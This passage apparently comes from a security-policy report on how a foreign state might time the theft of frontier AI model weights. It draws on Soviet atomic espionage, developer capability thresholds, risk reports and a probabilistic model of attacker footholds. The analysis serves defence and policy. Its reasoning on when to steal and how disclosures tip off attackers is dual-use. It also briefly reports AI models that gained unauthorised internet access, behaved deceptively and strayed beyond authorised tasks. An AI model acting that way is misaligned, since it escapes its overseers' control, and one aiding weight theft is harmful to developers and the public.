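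In April, the state could not have known which of these it faced. Anthropic's warnings and the restricted release made Mythos Preview look like a peak, and the export controls in June strengthened that impression. Yet Anthropic had released a better model three days before the controls, and the bypass that prompted them apparently revealed nothing special about it. A state that acted on official alarm would have chosen a model that was already losing its lead.

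### What the case says about decisive models

Mythos Preview is good evidence that a large jump in ability and the alarm it causes are not enough to identify a decisive model. It was far ahead of the trend, its developer treated it as dangerous, and the government soon applied national security controls to its successor. American rivals still matched it within three months.

The case is much weaker evidence against decisive models in general, because having Mythos Preview's hacking skill first does not stop other developers from catching up. Anthropic attributes the skill to the model's general strength in programming and reasoning, and Z.ai says that GLM-5.3's hacking skill grew faster than expected as the company scaled up training. If hacking ability tends to come with better programming, or with practice of the kind Z.ai gave its model, any developer that keeps improving its models will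 eventually acquire it.

The strongest argument that a model could be decisive is that automating AI research first could help a developer pull further ahead. Mythos Preview did not test that argument, because it helped Anthropic's researchers but was far from able to replace them. If a model did have this effect, its developer's lead should grow in the months after the model was finished. Anthropic's lead in hacking instead shrank after April, at least among published models. But a growing lead might first appear in unreleased models, where neither Epoch AI nor most foreign governments could measure it.

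## How Soviet intelligence recognised the atomic bomb project

In the autumn of 1941, almost four years before the first atomic bomb existed, Soviet intelligence learned that British scientists thought one was feasible. This is the best-documented case of a state spotting a rival's decisive technology in advance, which a state waiting to steal an unreleased AI model would also have to do. But the Soviet services collected what they could from the start rather than waiting, while their leaders were slow to believe the intelligence.

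### How secrecy gave the project away

Soviet physicists first learned about foreign nuclear research from open sources. German chemists discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, in December 1938 and published it almost immediately. In 1940 a New York Times article alerted Soviet researchers to American and German progress, according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb.

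*The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001) describes how the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American, British and German journals had stopped publishing new work on fission. Flyorov, who had helped discover spontaneous fission in 1940, concluded that those countries were developing nuclear weapons. Officials and senior colleagues ignored his letters, so in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin.

His inference was good but not certain, because the war had moved physicists everywhere to other military work. Shamberg does not think the letter decided anything. Leonid Kvasnikov, the intelligence officer in charge of scientific espionage, had more influence. He also noticed the silence, and it led him to ask Soviet officers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany to find out where uranium research was going on.

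A later attempt at secrecy also backfired. On 12 August 1945 the American government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the project that left out key technical details. The first version accidentally included a sentence about reactor poisoning, which can stop a nuclear reactor from running, and the second version omitted that sentence. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), Soviet readers compared the two versions sentence by sentence, and the deletion showed them that reactor poisoning was important.

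### The British report and its readers

In July 1941 the MAUD Committee, a group of physicists advising the British government, reported that about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would make a bomb. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the rare form that a uranium bomb needs. Moscow had the committee's findings by October, at about the same time as American scientists. Shamberg credits the diplomat Donald Maclean with the first report from London, while Ord credits John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister. Holloway also names Cairncross in *David Holloway's Interview*, recorded in 2018 for the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

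Soviet intelligence quickly followed up a lead about uranium-235. Wilson Center's *Yellow Notebook No.1*, a set of notes from KGB files, records a request to London to check the lead through Cairncross. London confirmed on 17 December 1941 that two American scientists had visited Britain in November in connection with the subject, but Cairncross could not find out what they had come to do.

The leadership was much harder to convince. Lavrenty Beria, who ran the secret police and foreign intelligence, thought the information from his British spies was suspiciously good. He feared an enemy wanted to lure the Soviet Union into spending heavily on a weapon that would never work. The German army was also advancing on Moscow, so a bomb that was years away was not urgent. Beria sent Stalin a summary of the British work in March 1942, but Stalin also suspected a trick.

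Stalin ordered a small research project on 28 September 1942, after separate reports of German work on a bomb. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who would lead it, first saw the British material that October or November, about a year after Moscow obtained the findings. He judged that very good physicists had written it and that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought. Rudolf Peierls, the physicist whose calculations had prompted the MAUD Committee's work, noted in The New York Review of Books that Soviet leaders had consulted several scientists before deciding to start the project, without telling them about the intelligence.

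Kurchatov's colleagues had the expertise to check the British figures. Two of them, Yakov Zeldovich and Yuli Khariton, had calculated in an unpublished 1941 paper that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium-235, close to the British figure. A country without such physicists could have received the same report and been unable to judge it.

But experts could also be wrong. In February 1941 the physicist Viktor Maslov urged the defence ministry to start a military uranium programme (Maslov, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, 1941). In April the Radium Institute, a leading centre of nuclear research, answered a proposal from his group by saying that practical use of fission energy was "a more or less distant prospect" (Wilson Center Digital Archive, *Conclusion of the Radium Institute of the Academy of Sciences*, 1941). Khariton later found that the group's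 bomb design would not have worked, so the sceptics had a point, but they misjudged how soon someone else could build a bomb.

### From recognition to a crash programme

Kurchatov's endorsement brought him few resources. Wilson Center Digital Archive's *About Implementation of the Decree No. 2352* (1943) shows that a uranium separation device due by 1 January 1943 was still only a draft in February. By April 1944 his laboratory had 74 employees, 25 of them scientists. In a letter to Beria that September, held by the Wilson Center Digital Archive, he complained that the state of Soviet uranium work was "completely unsatisfactory".

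The table compares the main information that reached Moscow, mostly as Ord dates it, with the state of the Soviet project at the time.

| Date | What Moscow learned | State of the Soviet project |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1941 | British scientists think a bomb is feasible | Halted by the German invasion |
| March 1943 | Reactors can run on natural uranium and make plutonium for a bomb | A new laboratory with few staff |
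| March 1945 | Implosion, which squeezes the bomb's core with explosives, could be useful | About 1,000 people or fewer |
| June to October 1945 | The design of the plutonium bomb in detail | A crash programme from 20 August |

Soviet spies warned that the Americans would test a plutonium bomb on 10 July 1945, and the test took place on 16 July. Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that he had seen no document showing that Moscow knew of the plan to use the bomb on Japan. Hiroshima came as a shock, and two weeks later Stalin made a Soviet bomb a top national priority. Soviet intelligence had recognised the project in 1941 and Kurchatov had grasped its importance in 1942, but Stalin did not fully act until 1945.

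### Why the spies did not hold back

The most valuable spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who joined the British project in May 1941 and worked at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, from August 1944 to August 1946. He explained that plutonium atoms split spontaneously so often that a simple bomb would fizzle, which made implosion necessary. Soviet scientists could not have found this for themselves, because they had no plutonium samples to measure. Others at Los Alamos helped Moscow, including the machinist David Greenglass and the physicist Theodore Hall. Historians identified another, Oscar Seborer, only in 2019, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019).

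Moscow had little reason to tell Fuchs to stop reporting until the Americans had a finished design, because each report did little to expose him. Kurchatov protected the sources by suggesting ideas in seminars without saying where they came from, and colleagues admired his intuition. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, Fuchs's access had high stealth, meaning it was likely to survive use. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, after the Soviet Union had tested its bomb.

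The information was useful long before the bomb design was complete. Soviet physicists had considered only reactors in which uranium was mixed evenly with another material, and had calculated that these would need enriched uranium. In 1943 spies reported that the British and Americans were planning reactors that used natural uranium. This prompted the Soviet physicists to try uneven arrangements, and they almost immediately found one that would work. The reports on plutonium also sent them back to an American paper from 1940 whose importance they had missed. If Moscow had waited for the finished bomb, Kurchatov would have spent the next two years planning evenly mixed reactors.

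Stealing early could also mislead the thief. In 1948 Fuchs passed on American ideas for a hydrogen bomb, which were wrong in important ways. According to Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, Soviet scientists worked on this design in vain until early 1954. Another group, which included Andrei Sakharov and had not seen Fuchs's information, developed a different design, which the Soviet Union tested in August 1953.

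### How much time espionage saved

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. According to Ord, historians often estimate that espionage brought the test forward by one to two years. Carnegie Quarterly reports that without intelligence the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952, which implies that intelligence saved it 16 to 40 months.

These estimates depend on what Soviet scientists would have discovered without spies. The historian Richard Rhodes favours two years, mainly because espionage revealed the plutonium route in March 1943, and Moscow would otherwise have learned of it from the Smyth Report 29 months later, in August 1945. Kurchatov could not make full use of this head start because he had few people and very little uranium for most of that time.

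American forecasts are a poor guide to how long the Soviet bomb would have taken without espionage. In October 1946 American intelligence expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953, according to the CIA. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* reports that in 1948 the physicist Arthur Compton thought it would take until at least 1952 and would not have been surprised if it took until 1970. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, but the gap between that date and the forecasts reflects American mistakes about Soviet science and industry as well as any time saved by espionage.

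National pride and institutional rivalry also affect the estimates. Holloway describes how Russian scientists and intelligence veterans have argued bitterly over who deserves the credit. Russia's foreign intelligence service is still releasing documents, and it has an obvious interest in which ones the public sees. TASS's *Russian intelligence declassifies batch of documents related to Soviet atomic project* (2025) reports that the October 2025 release included a 14-page memorandum by Kurchatov relevant to the choice of enrichment methods.

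The larger estimates may be too high, mainly because a bomb needs material as well as a design. Suppose the Soviet Union could not have had enough plutonium before mid-1949. If its scientists could have designed a bomb by 1948 without help, stealing the design saved no time. If they would have needed until 1951, the theft saved about two years. The spies also helped with the material by pointing Kurchatov towards plutonium, so their contribution is hard to separate from that of the factories.

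Uranium was a serious constraint. Kurchatov's first reactor was a graphite reactor, which needed about 50 tonnes, and in 1943 he had only a couple. In 1945 a Soviet team found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in Germany. Kurchatov said this saved a year in building the first reactor. The lowest common estimate of the time saved by all the espionage is also a year. The first reactor started in December 1946, and the first one that could produce plutonium for a bomb started in June 1948.

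Kurchatov had hoped to have a bomb in 1947. He missed that date by two years even though he already had the American design, so the main delays in the later years probably came from industry. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the programme, about half of them mining or prospecting for uranium. Espionage plausibly saved one to two years, but the lower end seems easier to defend.

### A physical threshold and a series of models

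Before anyone had built an atomic bomb, physicists could calculate roughly how much uranium it would need. Governments have no comparable way to calculate which AI model will be able to automate research, and experts disagree about whether any single model will be decisive. Kurchatov could judge the British report by checking its physics, but a spy's report that an unreleased model is remarkably good at research would be harder to verify without using the model.

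Moscow correctly identified the atomic bomb as a revolutionary technology, but the first version could not have decided a war with the Soviet Union. The United States had nine nuclear weapons in 1946 and 56 in 1948, too few to seriously threaten such a large country. A later study by the Russian weapons laboratory at Sarov, which Holloway described to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, concluded that even the roughly 1,000 atomic bombs America had in 1953 would not have won such a war. But it also concluded that by 1957 American hydrogen bombs could have turned the Soviet Union into a radioactive desert. Likewise, the first AI model able to do most research might not give a state that stole it a decisive advantage.

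### A design to build and a file to run

Fuchs gave Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, and the Soviet Union needed another 50 months to test its own. Khariton's team also had to check everything, because it could not be sure the description was reliable. A state that steals an AI model's weights can run them as soon as it has suitable chips, and can quickly find out whether they work.

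What Kurchatov learned about plutonium in 1943 was still useful after he had the full bomb design, whereas a new AI model makes its predecessor much less valuable. The Soviet case is therefore weak evidence that a state would steal every generation of models. It is a better precedent for stealing training methods, which a developer can combine and build on. A state that can steal a model's weights only once has more reason to wait than Moscow did.

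A state waiting to steal an AI model would also have to decide faster than Stalin, who took about a year to order even a small project after the British findings arrived. A government that hesitated that long in 2026 could have missed the entire period in which Claude Mythos Preview led Chinese models. However, ordering a theft costs much less than building a nuclear industry, so leaders may need less convincing. Soviet spies, for example, kept collecting secrets while Beria still doubted their reports.

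### Wartime secrecy and commercial publicity

Flyorov could learn something from missing papers because physicists normally published their results. AI companies already keep much of their research secret, so another missing paper would reveal little. A foreign government can learn about a new model from its launch, but companies have commercial reasons to advertise what their models can do, so the government has to decide how much of the publicity to believe. The launch may also come months after the best time to steal the model.

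Ord thinks spying will probably remain very effective, and that design secrets may be even harder to keep in peacetime or in a company. He estimates that even with security like Los Alamos's, key ideas would leak to rivals within two months to two years. He acknowledges that the Soviet Union had unusual advantages, including a large spy network and many communist sympathisers abroad. It was also an ally of Britain and the United States for most of the project, which made it easier for spies to justify helping. China may find fewer volunteers inside American AI companies, though it could offer money or pressure employees' relatives.

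An AI developer can still give itself away by changing its behaviour. If it suddenly tightened security around one unreleased model, a foreign intelligence service could draw the same conclusion Kvasnikov drew from the journals.

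## What capability thresholds and security measures reveal to attackers

Leading AI developers usually announce when they strengthen their safeguards, so a foreign intelligence service may not have to detect a sudden tightening of security around a model itself. Developers also publish capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they intend to strengthen those safeguards. A state with hidden access could use such an announcement to decide when to steal, but only if the announcement singled out the decisive model and came early enough.

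### What developers promise in advance

At least 12 companies had such frameworks by November 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, and one covers AI systems with enough access inside an important organisation to sabotage it. The fourth covers automated research in fields where fast progress could cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". This threshold is very close to the definition of a decisive model.

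For now Anthropic applies the fourth threshold only to AI research. It would consider the threshold crossed in either of these cases:

- Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.
- AI progress is twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and twice the fastest pace it has seen over three or more generations without such help. Automation must also be a plausible main cause, and the trend must seem likely to speed up further.

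METR found in October that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, which comes close to the second case, but the public scores did not clearly show further acceleration. Judging whether Anthropic has crossed this threshold is therefore partly a matter of forecasting, and a foreign intelligence service could not settle the question from test results alone.

A model may also be worth stealing even if it doesn't cross the threshold. In July Anthropic clarified that the threshold is not crossed if AI makes research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but other factors keep the overall pace constant. One such factor is that the easy improvements run out. A country further behind may still have many easy improvements left, so the same model could speed up its progress more than it speeds up Anthropic's.

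Crossing the threshold does not commit Anthropic to a particular level of security. The company recommends roughly SL4 for the whole industry at that point, but says it cannot promise to follow its recommendations unilaterally. Its own plans include ambitious security research and much fuller monitoring of AI development. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) tied security to capability more closely, publicly committing the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version included a promise to pause if the company could not provide those safeguards. Since the policy was rewritten in February 2026, outsiders can infer less from whether Anthropic's security changes.

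OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability in biology and chemistry, hacking or self-improvement. For a model with "Critical" capability, it also requires safeguards during development. In November 2026 OpenAI described a further required review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommends security at about SL4 for a model that could fully automate the company's AI research, and lower levels for other thresholds.

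Anthropic and Google DeepMind both reserve their strongest security recommendations for models that can automate AI research. The recommendations show a foreign intelligence service what kind of model the companies would least like to lose, which it could probably have worked out without them, but they don't reveal which model that will be.

### What the activation of ASL-3 gave away

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards meant to withstand sophisticated attackers who lack state backing. All its earlier models had used a lower standard. Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to model weights and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that store the weights.

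Anthropic announced the new safeguards for Opus 4 before deciding whether the model had crossed a dangerous capability threshold, though the announcement looked like a statement that it had. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the safeguards, but the company prepared them because it thought a model in the near future might. It applied them to Opus 4 while still testing the model, and said it might relax them if they proved unnecessary.

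A foreign intelligence service could therefore have learned that Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 would help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. This was of little use to a state with its own weapons scientists. The announcement gave no reason to think that Opus 4 could automate research. A state that had used its only chance to steal a model on Opus 4 would have had an outdated model within a year.

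Anthropic disclosed more practical information in the same month, when it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider whom a state had compromised. Anthropic reasoned that the danger from weapons came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a trick that defeats the safeguards was more likely to lead to this than theft. This reasoning is sensible for terrorism, but publishing the new standard also let anyone learn that it did not cover a state's informants.

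ASL-3 later became routine, so the label no longer distinguished an important model from an ordinary one. Anthropic was still using it for its most capable models in August 2026.

### How much an announcement should change an attacker's mind

Under Bayes' rule, how far a piece of evidence should change a belief depends on how much more often the evidence appears when the belief is true than when it is false. The numbers below are illustrative.

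Suppose a state thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is decisive. It also thinks the developer would announce stronger safeguards for 90% of decisive models and 30% of other models. After an announcement, the chance that the model is decisive is:

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.42 = 43%

The announcement more than doubles the state's confidence, but the model is still more likely to be ordinary. If the developer makes the same announcement for 90% of all models, the state's belief stays at 20%. The table adds two cases in which the state sees no announcement.

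| Developer's practice | What the state sees | Chance that the model is decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Announces 90% of decisive models, 30% of others | Announcement | 43% |
| Announces 90% of all models | Announcement | 20% |
| Announces 90% of decisive models, 30% of others | Silence | 3% |
| Announces 30% of decisive models, 90% of others | Silence | 64% |

In the last row, the developer keeps quiet about most of its important models and talks freely about the rest. An attacker then learns more from the developer's silence than from an announcement in the first row.

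Whether 43% is enough to act on depends on how long the state expects to keep its access, and a weak signal is most dangerous to the developer when the state expects to lose that access soon. Suppose the state can steal once and is sure that the decisive model is either this one or the next. The decisive model is worth 10 to it, the other is worth 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the state has a 90% chance of keeping its access until the next model, it should steal now only if it is at least 44% sure of this one, so the announcement leaves it almost indifferent. If it has only a 50% chance, 27% is enough, and the announcement changes its choice from waiting to stealing.

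A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise the state's belief from 43% to 69%. But independent evidence is rare. Ten newspaper stories about one announcement count as one piece of evidence. Nobody can measure the 90% figure, because no developer has yet had a model that everyone agrees was decisive, so a state has no record of how developers behave when they have one.

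### What Anthropic disclosed in August 2026

Anthropic published a risk report on 14 August 2026 covering its models as of 15 July. According to the security blog ai.rud.is's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's protections for model weights are meant to stop criminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. Sophisticated insiders and states with new chains of zero-days are out of scope, and Anthropic said that no frontier developer could yet stop them.

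This probably told a capable intelligence service little about whether it could get in. RAND had described the difficulty publicly in 2024, and a service with a foothold would know more about the real defences than any reader of the report. Anthropic's expectations could be more useful. According to ai.rud.is, the company thinks weights are becoming harder to protect because it keeps adding computing sites with uneven security and AI improves attackers' abilities faster than defences mature. A state that believed this would expect its access to last and would have more reason to wait. But Faisal reports that Anthropic also said it was investing heavily in stronger security, which would give the state a reason to act sooner.

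Anthropic listed ten security controls but redacted its caveats about six of them and did not say which six. It also omitted specific weaknesses in its monitoring of AI agents from the public version.

The report's most valuable disclosure for a thief was probably that Anthropic had an unreleased model, which it called Model 2. The company was using it heavily for coding and other internal work and had no plans to release it. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's version of a general capability index, or about a month of progress. On a test built from problems that Anthropic's researchers had faced, it found the underlying cause 62.8% of the time, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5.

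A state looking for the best general model might have ignored Model 2, while one looking for help with AI research would have noticed it. The research test probably exaggerates the gap between Model 2 and Mythos Preview, because Anthropic had removed the problems that Mythos Preview could reliably solve. Anthropic thought a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%, and Model 2 scored well below that.

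A state that stole the first model to cross the threshold could be several generations too early to get the decisive one. Anthropic describes a doubling in the pace of progress as a potential early warning, but it most fears a feedback loop in which a year's progress is equivalent to making AI training between a thousand and ten billion times larger.

Mowshowitz thought it would be "extremely bad" if someone stole Model 2 and criticised Anthropic for still guarding it at ASL-3. He also praised the company for revealing the model when it did not have to. Both judgements are reasonable, but the situation was awkward because the public learned at the same time that a valuable model existed and that its defences were not designed to stop a state.

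### Why developers held models back in autumn 2026

Developers hold models back for many reasons, so a decision not to release a model isn't a reliable sign that it is worth stealing. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it regularly trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026) instead attributes the decision to concern about risk. A foreign analyst who relied on the summary would have thought Model 2 more alarming than Anthropic said it was.

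Axios also reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of a model called Astra because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. This was closer to a real signal, since it concerned a specific ability that states want. But, as with Opus 4, the company had not established that the model was that dangerous.

Two events at OpenAI that autumn were harder for outsiders to interpret. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, and explained in November that a research model had gained limited internet access. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's safety chief said the model had fallen short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

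OpenAI's explanation for the pause points to a containment failure, which could happen with a model of no special importance. A foreign service that knew only about the pause might have suspected a breakthrough instead. The Wall Street Journal reported that the shelved model, GPT-6.1, was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. A thief would inherit those faults, so the model could even be a poor one to steal. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so GPT-6.1 might have been the company's best available model only briefly.

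In December, officials' remarks about encryption gave stronger evidence of an unreleased capability. According to Faisal, the NSA warned on 2 December that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. Mehta reports that American officials had revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic had both developed software that could break certain encryption standards. Eight companies, including Apple and Cloudflare, jointly urged organisations to adopt encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

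The joint statement did not name the companies behind the discoveries. Officials named them in their remarks but did not identify a model. A state that wants to read encrypted messages needs the code-breaking method, and if it stole the weights of the model that found the method, it might still need a great deal of work to reproduce it. Every foreign government also learned from the remarks that such methods exist, much as Moscow learned from the British report of 1941 that a bomb was feasible. Some governments may now look for the methods themselves.

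These discoveries will lose value as organisations change their encryption, which favours stealing them early. They will keep some value because adversaries are already storing encrypted material to read later. The timetable for stealing a research model is different, so a state interested in both could not plan both thefts for the same date.

### What different sources can tell a foreign service

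Every source of knowledge about a new model is late, vague or unreliable in some way. The table is a rough comparison.

| Source | When it becomes available | Reliability | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public tests | Usually after release | Good for the skill they measure | Miss models in internal use |
| System cards and risk reports | On release, or a month or more after a model enters internal use | Detailed, but written by the developer | Redactions and errors |
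| Data-centre construction | Often long before a model exists | Good for the scale of computing | Says nothing about what a model can do |
| Officials' statements | When a government chooses to speak | Good evidence that something exists | Seldom identify a model |
| Press leaks | Sometimes before an announcement | Very uneven | May lack context or a true explanation |
| Insiders | Potentially within days | Depends on their position and honesty | Can't report what nobody knows yet |

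System cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's abilities and risks, usually come out promptly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview was published the day the model was announced and described a "striking leap" in test scores, but this was too late to help a state that wanted to steal the model before then. The cards also contain mistakes. More than two weeks after releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected its summary of the model's alignment risk from "low" to "very low". In August it raised its estimate of the broader risk back to "low" because of recent security incidents.

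Risk reports can cover internal models but take longer. Anthropic's pilot report in 2025 described the risk in early summer, based mainly on evidence up to 20 August. Under its current policy, Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months, with information up to 30 days old. If it decides that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than any it has already analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. A state without informants could therefore learn of an important model about a month after Anthropic made that decision, which would be useful if the model stayed in internal use for more than a month.

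New data centres give the longest warning because nobody can build a large one in secret for long. They show that a developer expects to use far more computing power, perhaps for a much better model or for more customers. A state could use that knowledge to decide when to start preparing a theft, but not when to carry it out.

Press reports can show how highly a government values a model. In June, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, noted a report that Anthropic had placed about six engineers with the NSA for offensive hacking operations. If the report is true, American intelligence had found the company's models useful. This is better evidence of a model's value than the developer's advertising, although it came two months after Mythos Preview was announced.

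Insiders could give attackers the earliest and most specific information, and they can include people outside a company's staff. In spring 2026, a few contractors gained access to Anthropic models beyond their assigned work. They could use Mythos Preview for about two weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. They took no weights, but anyone who can use a restricted model can assess it without waiting for the company to describe it.

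A state with a foothold in a developer's network does not automatically have this knowledge. Files may show that a model exists and how large it is, but the people who use it every day know whether it has changed their work. China has both kinds of source in AI 2027, but a real state might not.

### Whether developers themselves know

An informant can pass on only what someone inside the company understands, and developers often can't tell how important a model will be until they have trained and used it. But they have some foresight. Before Opus 4, Anthropic expected that its next models might need stronger safeguards, and developers always know roughly how much computing power they are committing to a training run.

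More exact predictions have proved difficult. Anthropic's first policy called for a safety margin so that tests would give warning before training scaled up another sixfold. After a year, the company admitted that its methods could not predict this confidently and dropped the fixed margin in October 2024. At that point it was relying on observation and rough forecasts, according to its policy updates.

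Testing a finished model has become harder too. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it liked. By August it was even less confident, because its most concrete tests could no longer measure improvements. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* recommends larger staff surveys with more detailed answers. Such surveys can show how useful a model has become only after staff have used it.

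Anthropic's review before internal use has to be brief. Mowshowitz notes that most of the evidence comes from earlier versions of the model saved during training, and that the company first released Model 2 internally on a limited basis, in places with better controls. A thief who took a model on the day training ended might therefore know almost as much about its importance as the developer did.

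This makes it harder for the attacker to time the theft. Before training, an informant could report the developer's hopes and budget. During training, test scores on early versions might suggest an unusual model. Researchers would need some weeks of internal use to know whether they could hand over work they had been doing themselves. A state that waited for that evidence would lose some weeks of advantage but avoid many false alarms. A state that stole the model before training was complete could get a version that lacked the most valuable abilities.

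Developers may also misjudge a model even after using it. The threshold for faster research depends on a trend over several generations of models, so the company might not recognise the first important model until it has built better ones. If the decisive model can be identified only in hindsight, a thief relying on thresholds or informants would learn of it too late.

### Disclosure, secrecy and silence

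Publishing less might give attackers less to work with, but it would also make outside scrutiny harder. The August report led people outside Anthropic to find weaknesses in the company's reasoning. Disclosure of security incidents had also let Congress ask precise questions. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar pressed Anthropic to say which models and dates its review of 141,006 test runs covered, and whether it could confirm that the three incidents it had found were the only ones.

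Secrecy could leave the American government knowing less than its rivals. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* warns that Chinese hackers inside a developer's network might understand its internal models better than American leaders do. Such hackers would lose little if the developer stopped publishing. States without hidden access would lose more, but they are also less able to steal the model. States that can get into the network but have no well-placed informant gain the most from public reports.

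Disclosure might also deter theft. A state may decide against stealing a model if it believes the developer will detect the attempt and Washington will retaliate. General descriptions of strong monitoring could encourage this belief. But a developer weakens the deterrent if it admits it can't stop a leading state, and fear of detection may only persuade a state to wait for a better model.

A compromise is to publish conclusions and show the sensitive evidence to fewer people. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its sabotage risk report, and METR published its assessment as *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that developers describe their security publicly in general terms and give a designated government agency the details on request. The White House has been more secretive. Officials did not plan to publish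 even the details of their August framework for reviewing models before release, according to the Center for AI Safety.

Redactions can also be informative. Anthropic promises to disclose the existence of each redaction and to aim to explain it briefly. This helps readers judge how much they are missing, but a foreign service could compare successive reports to see which subjects had become more sensitive. If Anthropic normally published a figure for research speed and suddenly withheld it, a reader could infer that something had changed, as Georgy Flyorov did from the physics journals.

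A developer can avoid this by treating every model the same way. It could withhold the most sensitive figures, publish on fixed dates, and apply strong security before it knows whether a model needs it. This is the 90%-and-90% case in the Bayesian example, in which an announcement leaves the attacker's belief at 20%. The approach is expensive because the developer has to protect ordinary models as if they were important, but it protects a model whose importance nobody has recognised yet.

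Some of Anthropic's promises can't become routine in this way. Anthropic writes the 30-day analysis because an internal model is unusually risky, so publishing it singles that model out. Keeping a promise to pause could reveal even more. Anthropic says it will delay development and release as needed if it has a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If Anthropic explained a pause in those terms, a waiting state would learn that the model was exceptional, that no rival was close, and that the weights would stay where they were for a while.

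## What delay is worth when the attacker can wait

A state that has identified the model it wants still has to copy the weights while they are worth having. A patient attacker may already be inside the developer's systems when the decisive model appears, so the useful measure of delay is how long the defences keep the attacker from copying the weights after that. Defenders often measure delay from the start of an attack to the first theft, which makes sense against a thief who takes the first model within reach.

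The decisive period is the time when a completed theft would still give the rival the advantage it wants. It can start before the developer announces the model, and it ends when the rival catches up through its own work or the model stops mattering.

### The attacker's chances in a decisive period

The following calculation is original to this report. Suppose an attacker repeatedly gains and loses a foothold that gives access to the weights. Each foothold lasts A months on average, and regaining one takes R months on average. Both times are exponentially distributed, so the chance of losing a foothold in the next month doesn't depend on how long the attacker has held it.

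An average cycle lasts A + R months, and the attacker is inside for A of them. At a given moment it is therefore inside with probability A/(A + R). Suppose the decisive period lasts three months and the theft needs three months of unbroken access. The attacker must be inside when the period begins and stay inside until it ends:

chance of a three-month theft = [A/(A + R)] × exp(−3/A)

If copying takes only a moment, the theft fails only if the attacker is outside at the start and does not get back in for three months:

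chance of a momentary theft = 1 − [R/(A + R)] × exp(−3/R)

The table also gives results for a theft that takes one month, which an attacker can still complete if it gets in early enough.

| Average foothold (A) | Average time to re-enter (R) | Theft takes a moment | Theft takes one month | Theft takes three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6 months | 80% | 71% | 52% |
| 12 months | 9 months | 69% | 61% | 45% |
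| 3 months | 6 months | 60% | 39% | 12% |
| 3 months | 9 months | 46% | 30% | 9% |

Suppose a developer makes its network harder to enter, so that R rises from six months to nine. This delays the first break-in by an average of three months. For a theft that takes only a moment, the average time the developer keeps the model to itself during the decisive period is [R²/(A + R)] × [1 − exp(−3/R)]. With an average foothold, A, of 12 months, this time rises from 0.79 months to 1.09, a gain of about nine days. Leaving R at six months and cutting the average foothold to three months would gain about 24 days.

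Waiting is also safer for an attacker that can get back in. If footholds last 12 months on average, only 37% survive a year. But an attacker that can re-enter in six months has a 68% chance of being inside a year from now, through either the same foothold or a new one. The two-period rule from the mathematical model should use the higher figure for persistence, as long as getting back in takes few resources.

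No public figures exist for A or R at an AI developer, and figures from Volt Typhoon's footholds in utilities are a poor substitute. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing defences but can't predict whether a theft will succeed.

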